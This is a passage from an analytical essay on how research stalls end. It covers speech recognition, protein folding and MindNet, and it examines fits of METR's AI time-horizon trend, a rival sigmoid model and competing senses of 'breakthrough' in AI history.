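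Fortner's 80% agrees with the Cambridge result, but his flat line wrongly suggests that progress stopped in 2001. Progress continued, though it had slowed sharply by 2004. In relative terms, the error rate fell by about 15% a year between 1995 and 2000 and by about 6% a year between 2000 and 2004, as far as results from different recordings can be compared. NIST, the American standards agency, also kept testing conversational speech recognition after 2002, which Fortner gave as the final year. It started a new series of evaluations in 2002 that included telephone conversations, and IBM's 2004 result comes from a later round of that series.

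Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied to Fortner in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He conceded that DARPA had dropped some projects on spoken dialogue, but attributed this to the attacks of September 2001, after which the agency funded a large programme to interpret foreign speech and text. He argued that a single accuracy figure meant little without context, since deployed systems reached the high 90s on narrow tasks. Most of his reply defends the usefulness of imperfect tools, which does not answer Fortner's point about conversation. But he also expected that "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe".

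On the random-arrival model, Fortner's evidence was moderate. If breakthroughs come once every four years on average, nine years without one favour "stopped" over "unchanged" by about 9 to 1. But one every four years is a generous guess for speech recognition. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) dates the biggest single advance in the field to nearly four decades earlier, when researchers learned to train hidden Markov models automatically. If advances of that size come once every forty years, a nine-year gap has a probability of 80% and is hardly evidence that they have stopped.

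Specialists already knew that hidden Markov models, the dominant method in speech recognition, had weaknesses. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009), Baker, Deng and colleagues set out to collect research directions that could lead to "major paradigm shifts". One remedy they discussed in Part 2 (2009) was to store examples of real speech and match new sounds against them directly. Fortner read the group's proposals as an admission that speech recognition would first need artificial intelligence.

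Chin-Hui Lee, a member of that group, and his student I-Fan Chen showed how much the recognisers relied on guessing words from context. According to *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a January 2013 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, they kept the sound-matching part of a recogniser fixed and weakened its language model step by step. The error rate on sentences from the Wall Street Journal rose from 5.1% with a model that considered the two preceding words to 69.2% with no language model. A later update to the post warns that the experiment is a poor way to compare machines with people, because the results also depend on how the two parts are weighted. Still, researchers had good reason to look for improvements in sound matching.

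Neural networks were an obvious candidate, because researchers had tried them for this purpose around 1990. Hinton and colleagues explain that the hardware and training procedures of the time could not handle networks with many layers and large amounts of data, and that networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) did not outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them. Opinion then hardened against neural networks. Athanassios Protopapas, commenting on Language Log in 2016, recalled that when he proposed to work on neural networks for speech in a 1996 job interview at the research company BBN, he was "almost laughed out of the room".

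When Fortner wrote, deep networks had been doing well since 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded speech, and this success led several laboratories to try larger tasks. The decisive result on Switchboard came a year after his essay. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and reduced the error rate on a set of telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%.

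At first, this did not look like much of an improvement. The Microsoft group's best system with Gaussian mixtures had already reached an error rate of 18.6% on the same calls, but it had needed 2,000 hours of training speech, adaptation to each speaker and several passes over the recording. The deep network did as well in a single pass after training on 309 hours of speech. So a breakthrough can come before the jump in performance that makes it famous. A plot of only the lowest error rates would have shown almost no change in 2011, although the method had changed completely.

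Hinton and colleagues also list error rates that show where the improvement came from, measured on Switchboard calls from the 2000 evaluation:

- Gaussian mixtures trained on 309 hours: 23.6%.
- A network with one hidden layer that saw one frame at a time: 26.0%, which is worse.
- The same network with five neighbouring frames on either side: 22.4%.
- A network with seven hidden layers and about as many parameters: 17.1%.
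- The seven-layer network after further refinements of the training: 16.1%.

Depth therefore contributed the largest part of the improvement, and a wider view of the sound most of the rest. Preparing the layers one at a time before the main training, the idea that had drawn attention back to deep networks, helped but was not essential. Its benefit on this task was less than one percentage point, and researchers soon found that networks with carefully chosen random starting values could do nearly as well. In a short paper of the same title, Yu, Seide and Li (2012) credit two things with making the training possible, this procedure and affordable graphics processors, which made training ten to a hundred times faster. Researchers also had to give up the assumption that a network could not tell thousands of context-dependent sound states apart.

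The stall in speech recognition ended mainly through an old idea with more computation, helped by several smaller new ones. Data mattered less at first, since the deep network needed less than a sixth of what the best older system used. The stall fits both a scarcity of breakthroughs and a change of research direction. The old method had stopped yielding gains, and the remedy came from a line of work that most of the field had abandoned for the statistical methods that IBM's researchers had helped to make dominant. Newcomers played only a secondary part. Hinton's group in Toronto came from neural network research, but the teams that applied the method to large tasks worked at Microsoft, IBM and Google, and Li Deng of Microsoft had helped to write the 2009 appeal for new directions.

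Specialists underestimated the recovery even while it was under way. In 2015 Saon and colleagues expected machines to reach human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade, but thought this would probably take several orders of magnitude more training data. Little more than a year later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. Xuedong Huang, a co-author, wrote in the discussion under Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) that he had not expected to reach parity that year. In the same discussion, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum admitted that he would have bet against ever seeing it.

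Part of the surprise came from a new estimate of human error. The IBM forecast assumed a rate of about 4%, but Microsoft measured a higher one, which made the target easier to reach. In its reply, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM tested human transcribers again and concluded that parity on Switchboard was attainable but not yet achieved. It described parity on calls between friends and relatives as "a distant dream".

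From 2011 to 2016 the error rate fell by about 18% a year, slightly faster than in the late 1990s, but this did not make up the ground lost in between. Had the trend of 1995 to 2000 continued, the error rate in 2016 would have been about 1.5%, roughly a quarter of what Microsoft reported. That is well below every estimate of human error, so the test could hardly have shown a full recovery. The 2000s were a lull between two breakthroughs for the field as a whole, but the start of a permanent slowdown for Gaussian mixtures. Fortner was right that "the approach of the last two decades has hit a dead end", but wrong to conclude that speech recognition was dead.

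### Protein structure prediction before AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and researchers have long tried to compute that shape from the chain's sequence. Since 1994 they have compared their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and entrants have three weeks to return predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Some targets resemble proteins of known structure, which can serve as templates. The hardest targets, called "free modelling" targets, have no usable template.

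The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The judges lay the predicted structure over the true one, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and average the four percentages. A prediction with 15%, 30%, 50% and 75% within these limits scores 42.5, which means the rough outline is partly right and the details are mostly wrong.

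After the seventh contest, in 2006, the organisers' report *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* found enormous progress over twelve years. Typical template-based models had about doubled in quality, and free modelling had gone from nearly random results to impressive ones for some small proteins. Yet the change from one contest to the next had often been modest, so an observer who had followed only two contests could easily have reported a stall.

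The report also counts the predictions that improved on the best available template by more than 10%. There were none in 2002, four in 2004 and seven in 2006. The rise from four to seven could easily be chance. The rise from none to seven probably isn't, but because the contests were two years apart, it took four years to see that trend.

The usual account is that progress stalled on the free-modelling targets in the years up to about 2014. Scores were still low then. *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry under the auspices of the 11th critical assessment* examines 19 groups that took part in an experiment alongside the 2014 contest. Their first predictions for a set of very difficult targets scored 36.4 on average, and the best of five attempts averaged 40.9. After the groups received laboratory measurements showing which parts of each protein lay close together, these averages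 rose to only 38.1 and 42.0. The paper considers the possibility that the targets were too difficult for the methods of the day, even with accurate information of this kind.

Some of the flatness may have come from the contest itself. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13*, on the 2018 contest, notes that the targets differ every time, which adds noise to any comparison. They had also become substantially larger since 2014. The assessors divide large proteins into units for scoring, partly according to what the entrants manage to predict, so better predictions can lead to larger and harder units. Progress at CASP could therefore be hidden because the test grew harder as the systems improved, whereas the ceiling effect hides progress on a fixed test. The assessors try to correct for this by rating each target's difficulty, but the ratings cannot capture everything.

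Progress resumed with the use of co-evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only together with a matching mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare many related sequences, look for positions that change together, and infer which parts of the chain are in contact. The idea was old by 2014, but it requires large collections of sequences and a statistical method that separates direct contacts from indirect ones. Both became available gradually, and predicted contacts began to help with free-modelling targets in the contests of 2014 and 2016. DeepMind, an AI company new to the contest, then used deep learning to extract far more from the same signal, and its first AlphaFold led on the hardest targets in 2018.

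AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a much larger margin. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, its standardised score was two to three times that of the next group, depending on the class of targets. This score measures how far a group stands above the average entrant, so it shows DeepMind's lead over its rivals, not its accuracy. The lead is more striking because the other groups had also made major improvements.

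A forecaster in 2014 had mixed evidence. Sequence collections were growing every year, deep learning had recently transformed image and speech recognition, and contact prediction could be tracked separately from the final scores. But laboratory measurements that year had supplied information about which parts lay together and had barely helped. A careful reader might well have concluded that contacts were not the missing piece. The measurements set only a loose upper limit on the distance between two amino acids, whereas co-evolution points to pairs that touch. The importance of that difference was easier to see afterwards.

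The field recovered because growing data revived an old idea, deep learning made much better use of it, and newcomers with plenty of computing power took the last and largest step. Newcomers mattered more here than in speech recognition, where established laboratories did most of the research. Contemporaries had a reasonable chance of foreseeing steady gains from co-evolution, but little basis for predicting that a company from outside the field would take such a lead within two contests.

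### Stalls that did not end

The stalls in speech recognition and protein structure prediction are famous because they ended. Anyone who collects such cases will find that stalls end, whatever proportion of all stalls actually do. Counting only finished stalls also makes stalls seem shorter than they are. Suppose stalls last 20 years on average, with lengths distributed as in the random-arrival model, and a historian studies a group that all began 15 years ago. About half will have ended, after an average of between six and seven years. A historian who leaves out the unfinished ones will therefore underestimate the average length by a factor of about three.

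Critics can choose examples selectively in the opposite direction. Among many fields, a few will go a long time without progress by chance, and those are the ones people declare dead. A fair sample would include everything that specialists considered stalled in a given year, say 2005, and track what happened to all of it afterward.

Such a sample would include MindNet, Microsoft Research's first project, begun in 1991. According to Fortner, the program read a dictionary and linked each word to every definition in which it appeared. To decide what a word meant in a sentence, it looked for overlaps between the networks of the words around it. In "The driver struck the ball", for instance, the definition of golf connects "driver" with "ball", so the program would interpret "driver" as a golf club rather than a person in a car. Its developers later added encyclopedias and other texts and gave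 the links statistical weights, much as speech researchers had added data to their language models. It still could not reliably resolve ambiguous words, and Microsoft shelved it in 2005.

Language models now handle most sentences of this kind, but they learned to do so by predicting text, without needing a network of definitions. A sponsor who had funded MindNet through the 2000s, hoping its lull would end, would have been right that the problem could be solved but would still have lost the money.

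## What a fitted curve can show about a coming plateau

Counting breakthroughs takes decades, so most forecasters use measures that rise with every new model. They draw a curve through the past values and extend it. An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every period. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, starts the same way but slows after its inflection point and levels off below a ceiling. If AI progress follows a sigmoid, forecasters want to know before it flattens.

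### Why early data cannot settle it

The usual sigmoid is the logistic curve, *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the date of the inflection point. Long before *t*₀ it is practically identical to the exponential *K* × e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling. Measurement error can hide gaps of that size. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR says its current estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

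The early values also give almost no information about the height of the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later hardly changes the early part of the curve. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, since small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

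Doubling times are a better clue. On a logistic curve, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and by the inflection point the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its initial value. Lengthening doubling times are therefore some evidence of a plateau. Shortening doubling times count against a single sigmoid but are compatible with several in succession.

The airspeed record is an example of such a succession. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) traces it through three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

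Suppose that every new technique in a field raises performance tenfold before it is exhausted, and that a new one arrives every two years. If the techniques overlap, performance grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line continues for as long as new techniques arrive. When they stop arriving, growth ends within a few years, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier points alone.

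### METR's trend and its starting date

METR's forecast uses two fits. The first gives each model a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The second is a linear regression of the logarithm of that horizon on the model's release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. It extrapolated that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take people a month.

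The line has an *R*² of 0.98, so it accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the horizons run from seconds to hours and almost any steadily rising curve would account for most of that spread. *R*² would barely change even if the newest model had only half the horizon that the line implies.

The doubling time also depends on where the line starts. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The table shows the doubling times METR reports for the leading models and the yearly growth they imply.

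| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that update, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a working month of about 167 hours takes five more doublings, or 2.7 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.2 years at the fastest.

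Part of the difference between the two task collections comes from the tasks themselves. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes make the line steeper because they lower the early points and raise the late ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It did not repeat the measurements for models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new results. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from people who did them.

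Doubling times shorten on both collections, however, so a change of tasks cannot be the whole explanation. But 2024 could still be a convenient starting date, chosen after the fast growth had become visible. To guard against this, Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve predict data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, compared the predictions with later models' results, then added one more model and repeated this. On METR's horizons, Epoch's own index and a set of mathematics tests, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

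This supports a real acceleration around the end of 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. It is weaker evidence about a plateau, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling and most can only run straight or bend upwards.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the first of its two fits. The program that fitted each model's success curve had penalized steep curves, which made them all slightly too flat. For a strong model, which fails only on the longest tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is about six weeks of progress at the growth rate since 2023, so the trend still holds, though the mistake had slightly exaggerated it.

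### A rival curve with a ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the 15 models that led the field when they were released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had earlier fitted a sigmoid to older data and found an inflection point, where growth begins to slow, far in the future. With the newer data, Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

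A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in early June implies a particular ceiling. On the old tasks, METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

Their second model splits capability into two parts and multiplies them:

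*h* = γ₁ × *b* × (1 + γ₂ × *r*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, *b* is base capability, which comes from pretraining and other training that does not involve reasoning, and *r* is reasoning capability, which is zero for a model without reasoning training. Both *b* and *r* follow sigmoids in the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning training needs a strong base model and makes it considerably stronger. In the fitted version, base capability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning capability passes its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth from scaling was already slowing when reasoning training became the main source of progress, and METR's straight line spans both periods.

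The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of several identical sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. With three such components, all grow exponentially at first, and the product grows at three times the rate of each. One component levels off after each inflection point, until none is still growing. By the last inflection point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple from there. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs supply new components.

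The theorem is correct but covers less than the fitted model does. In the theorem, all components are present from the beginning and drop out one by one, so growth can only slow and doubling times can only lengthen, whereas METR found them shortening. The fitted model can reproduce this because its factor for reasoning starts at 1 rather than near 0, so the factor contributes nothing until reasoning training appears and then adds growth. The conclusion about breakthroughs also comes more from an assumption than from the data. If every component has a ceiling and no new ones arrive, growth has to end, and the paper acknowledges that this idea is "baked into" the model.

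### What the fits are worth

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. Because the horizons are in minutes, the newest models get nearly all the weight. Overestimating GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds 29 to the sum of squares, while getting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes wrong by a tenth adds 299. On METR's logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would count about fifty times as much as the Codex-Max error.

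The simple sigmoid benefits from this. A logistic curve with a 200-minute ceiling and the reported inflection date, drawn through o1's 40-minute horizon in December 2024, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 25 seconds. That is too low by a factor of about thirteen, but the miss adds very little to the squared error. Such a curve fits few models other than those released since late 2024.

The paper's errors, rounded, also depend on what each fit was trying to achieve:

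| Curve | Chosen to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | successes and failures on single tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | successes and failures on single tasks | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | successes and failures on single tasks | 2,875 |

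The simple sigmoid scores best, but it is the only model that was fitted to minimise this measure, so the ranking means little, as the last row shows. If reasoning contributes nothing, the two-part model with exponentials becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so with the right settings it could do at least as well as METR's 340. It scores 2,875 because it was fitted to a different objective. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

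They also acknowledge that all the errors are in-sample, meaning that they tested each curve on the same data they used to fit it. Extra parameters nearly always lower the error in such a test. METR's line has two parameters, the simple sigmoid three and the two-part model six, and the data cover only 15 AI models.

The two inflection dates also depend heavily on the assumption that base capability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid. With the possible exception of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without reasoning, every model on the list from December 2024 onwards is a reasoning model. The fit therefore has hardly any direct evidence of how base capability developed after it supposedly began to level off. The inflection date for reasoning is more than six months after the newest model in the data.

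The weaker claim, that the data cannot rule out a plateau, has independent support. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from 2026, fitted four trends to METR's newer data, including one in which ability approaches a ceiling. All four matched the past data about equally well. Under steady exponential growth, models reach a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and under one of the accelerating trends they reach it in November 2027. They almost never reach it under the trend with a ceiling.

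Ge and colleagues presented their work as a plausible alternative and said that continued exponential growth was plausible too. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still describe their aim as showing how fragile the existing forecasts are. Their evidence supports the claim of fragility better than the claim in the title.

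### How the forecasts fared

The simple sigmoid implied a ceiling of 200 minutes, and it failed almost at once. METR had published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper's date, but the paper's list omits it. That model's horizon on the old tasks was 289 minutes, well above the ceiling, although the uncertainty range of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Eleven days after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is now about 12 hours, or 3.6 times the ceiling. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling.

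These later results come from the new tasks, on which some models do better. GPT-5 gained the most, 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at a little over five hours. The lower end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 is also about five hours, so that model alone doesn't quite rule out the raised ceiling. METR also gets a shorter horizon for Opus 4.6 when it analyses the same data in other ways: 7 hours 11 minutes from the unpublished tasks alone, and up to 35% less than 12 hours with other reasonable success curves. These results are still above five hours, and Mythos Preview's is further above. The raised ceiling could be right only if there were several errors in the same direction.

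Alexander treats the paper as the prime example of announcing a plateau too early. He compares it to United Nations forecasts that kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and to energy forecasts that expected solar power to level off. The criticism is fair for the simple sigmoid, but the two-part model made a different forecast. Its curve stays close to METR's long-run trend until about 3 July 2026 and diverges only after that.

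Up to that date, the two-part model should have predicted growth at about METR's long-run rate. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate gives a forecast of four to seven hours for February 2026, depending on the task collection. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The forecast was probably too low, as was METR's seven-month doubling trend, but the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 includes the upper part of the forecast.

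The model's predicted plateau is harder to check. In June 2026, the model puts reasoning capability at half its ceiling. It puts base capability, which passed its inflection point a year and a half earlier, most of the way to its ceiling. The overall ceiling should therefore be a little over twice that month's level, or very roughly 15 to 25 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and none of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours. A plateau at 20 hours could therefore look the same on its chart as the start of another year of rapid growth.

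METR has not extended its time-horizon chart far enough to show whether the predicted plateau is occurring. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, two months before the forecasts were due to diverge. Other evidence, such as METR's later study of Anthropic, gives no sign of the plateau.

Longer tasks would help only if their difficulty rose with their length in the same way as before. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on the 228 existing tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems by looking at which systems solved it, and compared that with the time people need. For tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than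 one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute past exponential growth, but see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty should hold for tasks longer than the present ones. If difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 hours, horizons could flatten even while the systems improve as steadily as before, and if it hardly rises, horizons could increase sharply without any special advance.

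For anyone who distrusts all models of the process, Alexander proposes assuming by default that a trend of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that is *T* years old has a probability of *T* / (*T* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more years. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and gets a 22% chance that the trend changes within two years. This estimate depends on the starting date as much as METR's doubling time does. If the current trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, the same formula gives about 55%. Both figures include the possibility that the change is another acceleration.

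Even clear growth beyond 25 hours would not refute the idea behind the two-part model. Ge and colleagues predict a plateau unless there is a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning training, so a defender could attribute any further growth to such a breakthrough. The prediction is testable only if someone defines in advance what would count as one.

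## What counts as a breakthrough, and whether breakthroughs have become rarer

Ge and colleagues count reasoning training as a breakthrough. Someone with a stricter standard could object that reinforcement learning is decades old and that researchers were already prompting models to write out their steps in 2022. Both sides could agree on every fact about OpenAI's first reasoning model and still disagree about whether the field had a breakthrough in 2024, because people use "breakthrough" in at least three senses.

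### Three senses and four cases

"Breakthrough" can mean a new concept or the first convincing working version of an old one. In headlines it often means a large gain on some performance measure, whatever produced it. Under the definition given at the start, new concepts and first working versions can both qualify, but a performance gain alone cannot.

Back-propagation trains nearly all neural networks. It measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce that error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method of calculation in 1970, without neural networks in mind. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could teach a network's inner layers to find useful features. In the example Hinton recalls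 in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, a network turned the relationships in a family tree into a list of features for each person. The big gains in image recognition came only in 2012, once computers were fast enough.

AlexNet produced those gains. It combined back-propagation with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over a picture. Yann LeCun had used such layers to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet's builders added graphics processors and more than a million labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

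The Transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, is the network design behind today's language models. Earlier designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network) read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary. A Transformer uses attention, which calculates how relevant each token is to every other, and in training it processes all positions at once, which suits graphics processors. Translation systems had used attention since 2014, but the Transformer was new in dropping the running summary. Its first translation scores were only moderately better than the previous best, but it needed far less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which a Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation.

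| Case | New concept? | First convincing version of a known concept? | Jump in performance at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation, 1986 | No | Yes | No |
| AlexNet, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer, 2017 | Partly | Yes | Moderate in quality, large in efficiency |
| Reasoning training, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |

This table contains at most one breakthrough if the term means a new concept, and four if it means a first working version. The definition also changes when a breakthrough happened. Back-propagation dates from 1970 as a concept, from 1986 as a working method for neural networks, and from 2012 as a source of record scores. A historian could therefore accurately report either that AI has had hardly any breakthroughs since 2012 or that it has had one every few years.

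### The argument that breakthroughs are scarce

People who expect AI to slow for want of ideas usually rely on four claims:

1. Recent gains came mostly from scaling known ideas.
2. Scaling cannot continue at its past rate.
3. Only a new idea could replace it.
4. No such idea has appeared.

James Somers made an early version of the case in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony* (2017). "AI today is deep learning, and deep learning is backprop," he wrote. Back-propagation was by then more than thirty years old, and he suggested that the field might be at the end of a revolution instead of the beginning. Hinton complained to him that most conferences consisted of "making minor variations". In the same magazine's *The Great AI Paradox*, the MIT professor Patrick Winston was quoted as thinking "computational statistics" a better name than AI for the advances of those years.

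Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) opened with a remark by François Chollet, a Google engineer, that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus added that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He did not want to abandon it, as he later pointed out in Nautilus, but thought it needed other methods alongside it. LeCun, who had helped to found deep learning, made a similar criticism of one branch of it, large language models. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that they were "an off-ramp" on the highway towards human-level AI.

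Somers's observation about back-propagation still holds, since Transformers and reasoning models both learn by it. But the plateau he thought possible did not follow, because an old technique can support a great deal of new work. His article also appeared more than three months after the Transformer paper. The idea behind the next several years of progress was already in print, but its first results were in translation and gave outsiders little reason to expect anything more. Claiming that no such idea has appeared is therefore risky, because one may already exist without anyone having recognised it.

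The best-known reply to the low opinion of scaling is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they build in human knowledge to get better results. Within a few years computation becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use it outperforms theirs. His examples include chess and Go. On this view, the breakthrough is finding a method that keeps improving with more computation, and scaling it up is how the field benefits.

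Sutton has a good case against anyone who dismisses scaled-up systems as no advance. His argument is weak against the claim that scaling must slow down, because his argument depends on computation becoming exponentially cheaper. Under Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Most of that growth must have come from larger budgets, longer training runs and more specialised chips. If it continued to 2030, the largest training run would use roughly 3,000 times today's computation. Even if each operation became ten times cheaper, that run would cost roughly 300 times as much as today's.

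Reasoning training bears on the other two claims. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from later training. OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. If it is true, a leading company stopped scaling pretraining and still improved its models quickly by combining old ideas. A defender of the scarcity argument can reply that OpenAI only moved the scaling to another stage of training. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that this stage will lead to human-like learning. He argues that a system close to learning as people do would not need the practice environments that companies were paying for to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel, one after another. Even if he is right, gains from reasoning training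 could continue.

### Dividing progress between computation and algorithms

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the progress came from scaling. They rate an improved method by how much it reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. A method that halves the computation counts as a factor of two. Multiplying the computation used by this factor gives "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed.

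Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Their formula for the loss is

*L* = *A* / *N*ₑ^α + *B* / *D*ₑ^β

where *N*ₑ and *D*ₑ are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. The growth of those factors represents better methods. The fit implies that the computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023 this adds up to a factor of about 22,000, while the computation used in training grew about a million times. On a logarithmic scale, scaling therefore accounts for somewhat under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. A second calculation, based directly on predictive performance, credits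 scaling with 60% to 95% of the gains.

The share of improvement due to methods shrank over time. Ho and colleagues credit methods with about 41% of the improvement between a typical network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but with only about 7% between an early Transformer and GPT-3. They think the share shrank mainly because spending on computation grew so fast. When they allowed the rate of improvement in methods to change in 2018, they found no fall after that date, and if anything a slight rise. Their test could have missed a moderate change in either direction, but it provides no evidence of a collapse in new ideas after the Transformer.

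Their formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers and replaced one component at a time, such as the optimiser (which sets how far each parameter moves at each step), with its older equivalent. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings, including that from switching from LSTM to Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9.

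Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The Transformer reached an easy loss target with 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, and a harder one with 29 times less. By contrast, a modern Transformer kept roughly the same lead over one stripped of the refinements made since 2017, however large both became. The researchers then extended the curves to the computation used for notable models in 2023 and added published estimates for what they had not tested:

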